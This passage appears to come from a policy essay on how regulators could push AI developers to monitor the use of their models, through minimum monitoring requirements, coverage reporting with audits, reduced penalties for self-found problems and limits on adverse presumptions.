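If a developer does little monitoring because it costs too much, regulators can require the same minimum of every developer, so that none gains a competitive advantage by doing less. Shared tools would help small companies meet that minimum. If a developer has sincerely promised its customers privacy, the regulator should require it to disclose what it does not monitor and, where possible, to use monitoring that leaves the text with the customer. An adverse presumption against the developer would be unfair if the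 law allowed the promise.

A developer that fears liability needs a reason to believe that monitoring will not make its position worse. Reduced penalties for problems it finds itself can provide that reason, but only if inspectors have a realistic chance of finding the problems it doesn't look for. If the developer mainly wants an incident count that makes it look good, publishing the count alongside how much of the system's use was monitored removes much of the benefit. Audits and whistleblowers make the monitoring figure harder to fake.

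Regulators will often be unable to tell these motives apart, so compulsory coverage reporting with audits would be a sensible place to start. It is fairly cheap and useful whatever the motive. For the most capable models, lawmakers could also require a minimum level of monitoring and reduce penalties for harms that developers find by monitoring beyond that minimum. They could limit adverse presumptions to developers that fail to keep legally required records.
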